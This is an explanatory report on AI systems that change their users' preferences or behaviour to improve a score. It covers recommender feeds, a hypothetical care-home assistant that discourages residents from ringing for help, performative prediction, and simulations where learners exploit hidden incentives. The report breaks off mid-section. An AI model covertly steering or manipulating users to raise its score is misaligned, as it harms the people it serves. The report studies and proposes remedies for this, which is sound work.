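# AI systems that steer users toward behavior that keeps the system stable

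## What it means for a system to keep itself stable through its users

Many automated systems aim to improve a number, such as minutes watched on a video site, customers who return to a chatbot, or falls in a care home. Software that adjusts itself to improve such a number can do so by serving people better as they already are, which this report calls *learning*. It can also do so by changing what people like, how often they return, or whether they complain. This is *steering*, whether or not anyone intended it.

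Some AI systems score higher when users are predictable, keep using the system or have few incidents. Each of these scoring goals is a *stability objective*, and a *disruption* is any user behavior that counts against one, such as leaving, refusing or calling for help. Calling something a disruption doesn't mean the user did anything wrong. A resident who rings for a glass of water causes a disruption if ringing the bell lowers the system's score.

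### How a score reaches the user

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which few items, out of a very large stock, each person sees. The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for one of these, its "For You" feed. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code in May, a model takes a user's past activity and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

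score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

X gives likes, reposts and shares positive weights and gives blocks, mutes and reports negative ones, so a disruption is a negative term in a post's score. If a like were worth 1 and a block −20, a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a block would score 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and be pushed down. (These weights are invented. The real ones appeared to be missing from the code X published in January 2026, according to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI.) X says the negative weights are meant to push down posts that the user would probably dislike, which is a form of learning.

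*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which software tries actions and shifts toward those that bring more *reward*, the number that training tries to raise. A *myopic*, or short-sighted, system counts only the immediate reward, such as the user's next click. A *long-horizon* system adds up rewards over many later visits, so the user's future tastes affect the total. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that long-horizon training therefore creates a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

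The feed also affects what people do, and what they do becomes data for the next round of the feed, a circle known as a *feedback loop*. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard recommender designs leave out the feed's effect on people because they treat a viewer's preferences as fixed. The paper gives the example of a viewer who gets bored. Let *x* be the viewer's attention span and *y* the quality of the video on offer. Watch time is *y* × *x*, and attention at the next step is 0.5*x* + *y*, so half of the viewer's attention wears off at each step and good videos restore it.

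In a numerical example of this loop, quality is held at 1, attention starts at 1, and watch time rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, approaching 2. If quality is instead held at 0.5, attention stays at 1 and watch time stays at 0.5. Halving the quality cuts long-run watch time to a quarter, because the videos are weaker and the viewer also ends up less attentive than they would have been with better ones. A myopic calculation takes attention as given, so it would include only the first effect. In this toy case, the longer view is also better for the viewer, so a system whose score depends on how its users change is not inherently sinister.

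### Three things "stable" can mean

A stable user may be one who is easy to predict. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a feed that maximizes clicks does best by changing users' preferences until their clicks become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and calls it bold and surprising. Under this objective, users disrupt the system when they do something unexpected, such as dropping a hobby or following a whim. Russell derives all this from the feed's incentive, and whether real feeds have done it is an empirical question.

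"Stable" can also mean that users stay. Pinterest, a site where people collect images called Pins, is unusually open about pursuing this. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on its system, calls retention an important business objective that ultimately drives growth and revenue. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, by Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), later described the deployed system. In the ideal version of its objective, the system receives a reward of 1 whenever a user comes back within a set window and 0 otherwise, and it maximizes the sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

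Training on that directly is hard because returns are sparse and late, and no one can say with confidence which recommendation caused them. So the team looked for *proxy metrics*, easily measured quantities that stand in for the one that matters. They took users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks and looked for behavior that preceded a jump to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 percent made the jump. Saving Pins and following one Pin to the next in depth tended to precede it. After the team adjusted for how much each user had seen, skimming across many categories was associated with a lower chance of making the jump.

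For a system optimized for retention, disruption means users leaving or showing early signs that they will. On Pinterest, one such sign is opening a Pin and abandoning it almost at once, and the team gave that behavior a negative weight. A one-second cutoff for abandonment, applied to all users, improved the home feed's overall metrics, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among users outside the core group. After the team shortened the cutoff to half a second for those users, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16 percent, and retention trends stayed positive for both groups.

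Pinterest also rewards its model when a user engages with a Pin far from every interest in that user's history, on the theory that people stay longer if they have more uses for the site. The share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18 percent. It is hard to say whether the gain came from learning about interests people already had or from steering people by creating new ones, because the clicks and saves would look much the same. Researchers have since tried to state this distinction formally.

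In hospitals and care homes, stability usually means few incidents. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* reports that after a British trial installed sound monitoring, falls dropped by 49.2 percent, ambulance callouts by 63.7 percent, and safeguarding notices (formal reports of concern about abuse or neglect) by 51.9 percent. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* describes AI-equipped bedroom lamps in similar terms. When the objective is to reduce incidents, a disruption is anything that gets recorded as one. Unlike a fall, a safeguarding notice exists only if somebody files it, so the number can drop because care got safer or because people stopped filing. This is no reason to suspect the pilot, but it is a reason to ask what else the evaluators measured.

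These objectives can conflict. A customer who complains every day but never leaves helps retention and adds to the incident count, while one who quits without complaining hurts retention but adds no incidents. Whoever picks the objective therefore also decides which behavior counts as a disruption, and people disagree about who that should be.

### An invented example: the call bell

In a hypothetical example, a care home installs an assistant that talks with residents and directs staff to their rooms. Managers give it a better score when residents press the call bell less often. Residents have 150 needs a day. Before any change, they press the bell 200 times a day, since some press more than once, and 30 needs go unmet.

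| | Needs per day | Bell calls per day | Unmet needs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 200 | 30 |
| Version A | 150 | 120 | 10 |
| Version B | 150 | 120 | 80 |

Version A learns that one resident needs the toilet around six and another gets cold after lunch, and it sends someone before they call. Version B discourages calls by answering slowly, asking whether the matter is really urgent, and mentioning how busy the staff are. Software could learn to do this without being programmed to, by trying different replies and keeping the ones after which residents press the call button less often.

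Calls fall by 40 percent under both versions. Version A meets 140 of the 150 needs, while Version B meets 70, down from 120 before the change. A manager who has only the bell count cannot tell which version the home is running. The difference would show up when a need goes unmet, because residents under Version A would still ring and many under Version B would not.

Both versions have rough counterparts in care given by human staff. Under *intentional rounding*, nurses visit patients at regular intervals without waiting for a call. *Realist synthesis of intentional rounding in hospital wards*, a review of the practice, found that some staff credited it with letting them anticipate needs, and found some evidence linking this to less use of the call bell. Version B resembles a pattern reported in *Needs and Needs Communication of Nursing Home Residents with Depressive Symptoms*, an interview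 study. Residents described overworked staff who met their requests with incomprehension and irritation, so they kept their needs to themselves.

Calls can also hold steady, or even rise, when care gets better. In *Intentional Rounding versus Standard of Care*, a trial that assigned whole hospital units to rounding or to usual care, patients in the rounding units fell at roughly a seventh of the rate in the other units, though the margin of error was wide. They rang about as often, with 15.4 calls per patient against 13.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a children's emergency department, according to the review *Child/youth, family and public engagement in paediatric services in high‐income countries*, bell calls rose by 50 percent after hourly rounding began. The researchers guessed that families were communicating more with the care team. Satisfaction did not change,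 so this remains a guess, but a home that scored its staff on bell counts would have counted the change as a failure.

### Steering, manipulation and their neighbors

Version B looks manipulative, but plenty of steering is not, so we need tests for applying the label. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) organizes the problem around incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which can be phrased as four questions.

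A system has an *incentive* to change a person if it would score better once that person changed. The call-bell assistant had this incentive from the day the managers chose to score it by the bell count, before the software had done anything.

A system shows *intent* if it behaves as though it were pursuing that change. This does not require a human-like mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) restates the idea by saying it is enough that we can understand the behavior as the product of reasoning or planning about its effect on some objective. This test excludes accidents. If a faulty network cable made Version B answer slowly, residents would suffer just as much, but nobody would call it manipulation.

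*Covertness* means that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Many definitions center on this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but objects to tying the two together very closely. The call-bell case suggests why, since residents may understand that the assistant is there to reduce calls and stop ringing anyway.

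The last question is *harm*, or whether the person is worse off. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Process harm is getting around someone's capacity to reason, which they consider wrong in itself, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm requires that the attempt succeed and the result go against the person's interests. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in studies with 10,101 participants and found that how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effects on people.

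Open persuasion does well on most of these questions because the persuader's goal is visible and the listener can weigh the reasons and reject them. It can still overlap with steering. A health chatbot that openly argues for a flu shot is also steering if any part of its score depends on whether the user agrees; otherwise, it is only persuading.

With a nudge, a designer alters the setting of a choice, say by making the healthier meal the default. The designer chooses the change in advance and can be asked to defend it. In steering, the score determines which change is selected, and it may be one that no designer considered. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) contrasts nudges that promote people's welfare with *sludge*, which serves the interest of whoever set it up, often by making an action slower or needlessly complicated. Version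 B is sludge whether or not a person came up with it.

People also adapt to any tool they use. Someone might learn to speak to a voice assistant in short sentences, which may make the assistant more accurate. There is little to worry about if the assistant did nothing to cause the change and the person can drop the habit without losing anything.

Steering can also be good for people. LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues field-tested a car system that warns drivers when they are at risk of running off the road. With the system in use, cars came within 0.1 meters of the lane edge half as often during steady driving. Lane changes without a turn signal fell by 43 percent on freeways and ramps and by 24 percent on surface roads. If such a system were scored on near-departures, it would improve its score by changing the driver's behavior, which fits the definition of steering. But the driver hears every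 warning, knows what it is for, and is less likely to run off the road.

Cases get harder to judge when the system changes what people want. Franklin and colleagues stress that people act on their preferences and also come to prefer what they are used to doing. A resident who stops ringing because the assistant is tiresome may, after some months, no longer want to ring, and would then say yes if asked whether they were content. Franklin and colleagues propose looking at how a preference came about as well as what it is, and asking whether the person would accept that process if they understood it.

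## Mathematical results on when changing users improves a system's score

Simple arithmetic can illustrate Stuart Russell's argument that a feed can collect more clicks by making its users more predictable. If a feed shows one post at a time, about either politics or gardening, a viewer who is equally interested in both might click on half the posts about each. The feed then gets 50 clicks per 100 posts whatever it shows. A politics fan might click on 90 percent of politics posts and 10 percent of gardening posts. The two viewers have the same average interest, but the feed can show the fan only politics and get 90 clicks per 100 posts. Turning the first viewer into a politics fan would bring in 40 extra clicks per 100 posts, even if the posts got no better.

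Predictability alone does not raise this feed's score, though. Someone who clicks on 10 percent of posts is as predictable as someone who clicks on 90 percent, but brings in a ninth of the clicks. Russell's argument works when people's tastes narrow around something the feed can supply. A system scored only on the accuracy of its predictions does equally well with bored users and hooked ones.

### Two ways to predict well

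The idea that predictions change what they predict is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it predicted, and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a partial answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found in the 1950s. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast exactly matches the outcome it brings about.

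Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues applied this to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. θ stands for a model's settings, and the *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that people produce once that model is in use. The *risk*, Risk(θ, D), is the model's average error on data D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed, but here the data depend on the model, so θ appears twice in the error after deployment, Risk(θ, D(θ)).

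Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split that quantity in two. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are today. The bracketed term measures steering, or how much the error changes because people change. The equation is true by definition, since the added terms cancel, but it is useful because it shows that a model can have a low error through either learning or steering.

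Suppose users click on half of what they see. A model that always predicts a click probability of 0.5 doesn't change their behavior. A second model always predicts 0.9, and once it is running, users gradually change until they click on 90 percent of what they see, perhaps because the system displays a post more prominently when the model confidently predicts a click. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The second model's error is therefore 0.01 when a user clicks and 0.81 when a user doesn't.

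| Model's prediction | Risk on users as they were | Risk after deployment | Steering term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.32 |

The model that predicts 0.9 fits the original users much worse than the other model does, and it ends up with the lower error only because its users changed. A model that predicted 0.1 and drove clicks down to 10 percent would have the same error.

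A team would therefore discard the 0.9 model if it tested the model on stored clicks, where the error would be 0.41, but keep it if it tested on live users and measured the error after they had drifted, when it would be 0.09. Live tests would in this case select for steering that tests on stored data would have screened out, even though live tests are usually the better guide to how a product will perform.

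### What retraining finds

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means they repeatedly collect recent data, fit the best model to it and deploy that model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. This kind of stability does not imply that users are content or likely to stay.

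Both models in the table are stable. If users click half the time, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, and if they click 90 percent of the time, it is 0.9. A company that started with either model could retrain it for years without seeing a reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error after its own deployment. Of the two models in the table, only the one predicting 0.9 is optimal. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and that optimality is much harder to confirm. A company can check stability using data from the model it is already running, but to confirm optimality it has to know how people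 would respond to every other model. That requires either a good simulation of those people or experiments on them.

The field's best-known theorem says when retraining settles down. It has three ingredients:

- The error must be *γ-strongly convex* in the model's settings. Roughly, it curves upward by at least γ everywhere, so any fixed dataset has a single best model.
- It must be *β-smooth* in the data, so that changing a data point changes the slope of the error by at most β times as much.
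- The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly people react. When the model's settings change by some amount, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that amount.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point. After *k* rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the starting distance. If any of the three assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

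For the squared error used above, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1. Raising the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the click rate by the same 0.4, so ε is at least 1 and the example does not meet the theorem's condition. It could not have met the condition, because it has two stable models and there can be only one when the condition holds.

Steering can be a problem even when people react weakly enough for the theorem to apply. In a weaker version of the example, the click rate moves three quarters as far from 0.5 as the prediction does, so a prediction of 0.9 produces a click rate of 0.8. Now ε is 0.75 and the theorem applies. Retraining takes the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8, then to 0.725, then to about 0.67, and it eventually converges to 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. The risk there is 0.25, the highest of any constant prediction. A model that always predicted 1 would push the click rate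 to 0.875 and have a risk of 0.125.

In this family of examples, steering lowers the error whenever users move more than half as far as the prediction does. If they move only a quarter as far, predicting 0.9 gives a click rate of 0.6 and a risk of 0.33, and the company would do better not to steer them. Perdomo and colleagues describe stable points of "nearly minimal loss", which is accurate when people respond weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable solutions can be far from optimal and develop methods that directly minimize the risk after deployment. When the data are people's behavior, such a method will steer people if that lowers the error. Plain retraining does not optimize for this effect, since each round takes the latest data as given, but it can still produce a model that has changed people.

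The model that always predicts 1 is also wrong about its own users, who click 87.5 percent of the time. This is an instance of a more general result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies scoring methods, such as squared error, that normally reward a forecaster for reporting honest beliefs. Once the forecast can influence the outcome, the honest report generally no longer has the best expected score. For yes-or-no predictions with bounded influence, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best report as close as desired to a forecast that comes true, but this isn't possible when there are more than two possible outcomes.

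The convergence theorem also assumes that the company sees everyone's outcomes, but companies often see only some of them. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on only the observed outcomes can misdirect the process and undermine the convergence guarantee. Feeds have a similar problem, because someone who has quit the site produces no more clicks for training the next model.

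### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The equations above treat people as a single block of data that shifts when the model does. To work out which part of a person the system gains by changing, we need to map what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, a square represents the system's decision, a diamond represents its score, and circles represent the other relevant variables. Arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects. An arrow into the square means the system has that information when it decides. Arrows can't form a loop, so a person's opinions before and after seeing a post need separate circles.

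If the arrows lead from the decision, through a variable, to the score, then the diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on that variable, meaning that the system may be able to raise its score by influencing the variable. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal way of behaving, the expected score would be affected if the system could choose its effect on that variable separately from its decision's other effects.

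In the paper's example, a system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system can have an incentive to control those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them retroactively, so it has no incentive to control them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone could be better than this one. Without a route, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, but a route guarantees only that at least one choice does. Finding a route is therefore fairly weak evidence of an incentive, because the real system's numbers may not be ones that create it.

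The test would also flag both versions of the hypothetical call-bell assistant, since meeting residents' needs and discouraging them from ringing both raise its score. A person still has to decide which of these ways of raising the score is acceptable.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same graphical test applies to intent. Intent requires a route in the graph, but a route alone doesn't establish intent.

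*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies the method to feeds that learn by trial and error over many visits. A simple diagram of such a feed includes its recommendations, its record of recent clicks, and its reward. Every path to the reward passes through the click record, as the designers intend, and the diagram shows no apparent problem.

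They argue that this diagram needs another variable for what the user actually cares about, which the system never observes. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have identical records because both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the feed now offers each of them an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to click, and the click record can't explain the difference.

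Recommendations can change what people care about, so an arrow runs from each recommendation to these hidden opinions, and another runs from the opinions to later clicks, which affect the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this route *user tampering*. They count it as learnable if the system could raise its expected reward by changing the hidden opinions. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

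That last definition is precise, but nobody can retrain a commercial feed in a world where posts don't influence people. Researchers can do this in a simulation, where they write the rules for how people change, and the pair later built one.

### Removing the incentive

One way to remove the incentive to change users is to remove the path in the diagram that creates it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Changing the user then doesn't increase the feed's reward, because the separate model stays the same. That model has to predict what the original user would click on, without the influence of earlier posts, so they suggest training it on posts that people saw one at a time.

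Kasirzadeh and Evans see a practical problem with a feed that relies on an old model of a user's tastes. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, it will keep showing them few political posts and so serve them badly. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate changes that the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

They also doubt that remedies for a related problem, in which a system tampers with its own reward function, will help much. Several of those remedies require that the hidden quantity not affect what the system observes next. In a feed, the hidden quantity is the user's taste and the observations are clicks, so a feed that met this requirement would have nothing to learn from.

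Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general way to block the route. They call parts of the world *delicate* if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. They aim to give the system no reason to influence those beliefs in either direction, so that nobody has to specify which beliefs a feed should reward.

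A *path-specific objective* does this by scoring each action as if the delicate variable had developed as it would under some default action. The score still includes the action's other effects, so it keeps the learning term and drops the steering term. In the example of the two click models, the simplest version holds users at their old click rate of 0.5. The model predicting 0.5 then scores 0.25 and the model predicting 0.9 scores 0.41, so the designers pick the first, which leaves users alone.

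The paper also gives an example in which a simulated agent fetches ice cream. The agent can take a long path to a half-melted cone for a reward of 1, or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can also push the person into a river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person and collects the 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person as still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes in the world that it has no incentive to cause.

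A lot depends on the default designers choose for the delicate variable. They can freeze it at its current value, which is easy but open to the complaint about outdated tastes. They can write a rule for how it would naturally develop. Or they can simulate how it would change under a trusted policy, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled choice. Simulation also requires the most knowledge, because designers have to find a policy worth trusting and model how people would change under it.

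Even a perfect version of path-specific objectives wouldn't guarantee that people stay the same. Suppose the posts someone finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A feed with no incentive to alter their views will still show those posts because they are interesting, and the person will change. Farquhar and colleagues raise this case. They also simulated a feed whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it showed them. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and some occurred even when the feed chose topics at random.

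The remedy protects against one cause of change, the system's own incentive. It leaves the side effects of ordinary good recommendations in place.

The approach is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects once they extend beyond a single step, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator. Designers also need a way to observe people's beliefs and have to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which is an ethical question.

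### Changing people while learning from them

A system that steers people also changes the data it learns from. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this effect in a model trained on a sample of people and then released to everyone. They prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do on the wider population than on the sample. These limits rise with the share of people in the sample who react to the predictions, so a model that changes people more can reliably learn less from them about anyone else.

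Their worst case resembles the stable 0.9 model. Suppose a company tests a routing app in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, so its predictions look excellent, but drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The test data reflects only the drivers who follow the app, and retraining on it can increase the error. If people react strongly enough, the upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

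Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records to illustrate the size of these limits. Job centers may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and training that works makes the prediction less likely to come true. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816, or about 3 percent, changed within 14 days. With 95 percent confidence, the model's log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, would be at most about 0.30 higher on the whole population than on the training data. The limited sample size accounted for 0.01 of that, and the changed records accounted for the other 0.29.

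In a partly simulated exercise with another 41,585 people, the team varied the share sent to training from 1 to 50 percent and assumed that training always led to a job. The guarantee weakened as the job center helped more people. This does not justify helping fewer people, and it shows that the purpose of a prediction can be to change the people behind the data.

These are upper bounds, and the actual errors could be far smaller. The trade-off also does little to discourage steering. A company that cares only about its current users can change them and then predict them very well, as the 0.9 model did. The trade-off affects it when it tries to serve people it hasn't yet changed. For companies in that position, Rodemann and colleagues recommend relying on the original model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react.

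None of these results can determine the size of that reaction. In the click example, steering improves the score if users move more than half as far as the prediction, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about real users. The diagrams don't help because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they can't compare the strength of different incentives. A feed could have an incentive to change its users that is much smaller than its incentive to learn their existing tastes. It could also have a large incentive to change them but never learn to act on it during training.

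The convergence theorem and the 2026 limits also assume strongly convex errors, which the large neural networks in modern feeds generally don't have. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and concluded that practitioners lack a straightforward way to assess how severe the effect is in a given case. Researchers have proposed measuring a platform's *performative power*, or how far it can move its users, but this requires data on how people respond. The German exercise was only an illustration, because applying the limits properly requires historical records of a model's predictions, which Rodemann and colleagues say are usually unavailable.

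## Simulations of systems that can change their users

Simulations are a good way to study whether software will learn, during training, to act on an incentive to change its users. Researchers can specify exactly how artificial users respond, run a learning algorithm on them and see what it learns. The drawback is that these users change because somebody programmed them to, so a simulation can't show how much real people change. It can show which algorithms would exploit a given amount of change, and whether the remedies work.

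### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) did much of the early work on these simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The paper separates three often-confused properties of incentives. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise the score, *revealed* if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and *pursued* if the algorithm actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

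If a news site's algorithm is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, the algorithm has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones. The incentive stays hidden if the algorithm is short-sighted, because it is not rewarded when those readers leave. Even when the incentive is revealed, the algorithm may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

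A hidden incentive is still present, though, and a seemingly harmless change to the training method can expose it. Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of adding an *outer loop*. In the inner loop, a model adjusts itself after each prediction, as usual. The outer loop compares several such models and selects which to keep. The researchers mostly used *population-based training*, in which many learners run side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning.

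Researchers built two very simple "unit tests", which in software engineering are small checks of one specific thing. Each test offers a learner an honest way to score well and a second way that works by changing future data. The learner passes if it sticks to the honest way.

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each in any single round. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing slightly above 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but it removes the error on the first number from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25 per round.

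The second test is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes a full point from the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

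Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. When population-based training added an outer loop, they often failed, especially if the population was large and selection was frequent. Some learners happened to make their own later rounds easier, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them. This happened even though nobody had changed the score or set any individual learner to plan ahead.

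Oddly, some populations failed even when the program selected after every round, which made the outer loop's time horizon no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suspect that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it receives the better payoffs in the bottom row of the table and cooperation gets credit for them.

To check this, they dropped the outer loop and tried *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, even though it was set to ignore the future. However, it always learned to defect without a specially chosen first memory and opening state. So an outer loop isn't the only way to expose the incentive, but the other way they found is unreliable.

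Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. A learner that makes the next round easier then helps whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

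### A simulated news site

The same team then built a crude simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers grow more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and they visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict clicks. Each trial used 20 of these networks, each with its own copy of the readership, and the team ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without.

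Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and sped up the change in who was reading. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

More accurate networks might have more influence, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks of the same accuracy. Readers changed more under selection than under ordinary training when accuracy was above about 60 percent, and less when it was below that. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. If so, a test on a weak model could miss a problem that the same method causes in a stronger one.

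The paper acknowledges that readers in its simulation shift "by construction". Its finding concerns the difference that selection makes, which depends on the simulation's settings. The results held when the initial audience was evenly mixed and its composition changed faster than readers' interests did.

In this environment, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the environment because its copies become different from one another, so a recommender that has adapted to one readership makes the wrong recommendations for the next. Real groups of users also differ, which seriously limits the method's use outside toy problems.

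### Product teams as an outer loop

Companies also run outer loops, such as *A/B tests*, in which they give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. If a team always keeps the version that brings more people back, a long series of tests selects for retention, even if retention played no part in training any of the versions. A chatbot could win such a test by being more useful, but also by flattering people or ending every answer with a question that keeps them typing.

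Meta has described a loop like this for the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report taking a model through 15 generations, using data that included real user traffic. They ran seven-day A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025 and found consistent gains in engagement. These results establish that the loop exists and can raise engagement, but not whether users were better served or whether the chatbots had changed them.

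I would not push the comparison with population-based training too far.

Population-based training failed most often with large populations and frequent selection, whereas a product team compares a few versions over days or weeks. The team learns little more from each test than whether to keep a change. People also choose which versions to try and can refuse to ship a winner they find objectionable, which an automatic outer loop won't do.

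In a one-week test, a version benefits only from the changes in people that show up within that week. Slower changes carry over into later tests, but they give neither version an advantage because both randomly drawn groups include people shaped by earlier versions. Reshuffling users between tests therefore works a bit like context swapping. Keeping the same people in the same group for months would measure long-term effects better, but a team that chose versions based on those results would also be selecting for slow steering.

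### Polarizing first, collecting clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that the 2020 experiments used algorithms unlike those in modern recommender research. Their 2023 simulation used Q-learning to plan over a whole session of 30 recommendations. At each step, the recommender picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. Its only inputs are how often it has recommended each source and how many clicks each got.

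The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 percent chance for each of the other sources. Users change according to one rule. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a factor that averages more than 1. The click probability can't go above 75 percent.

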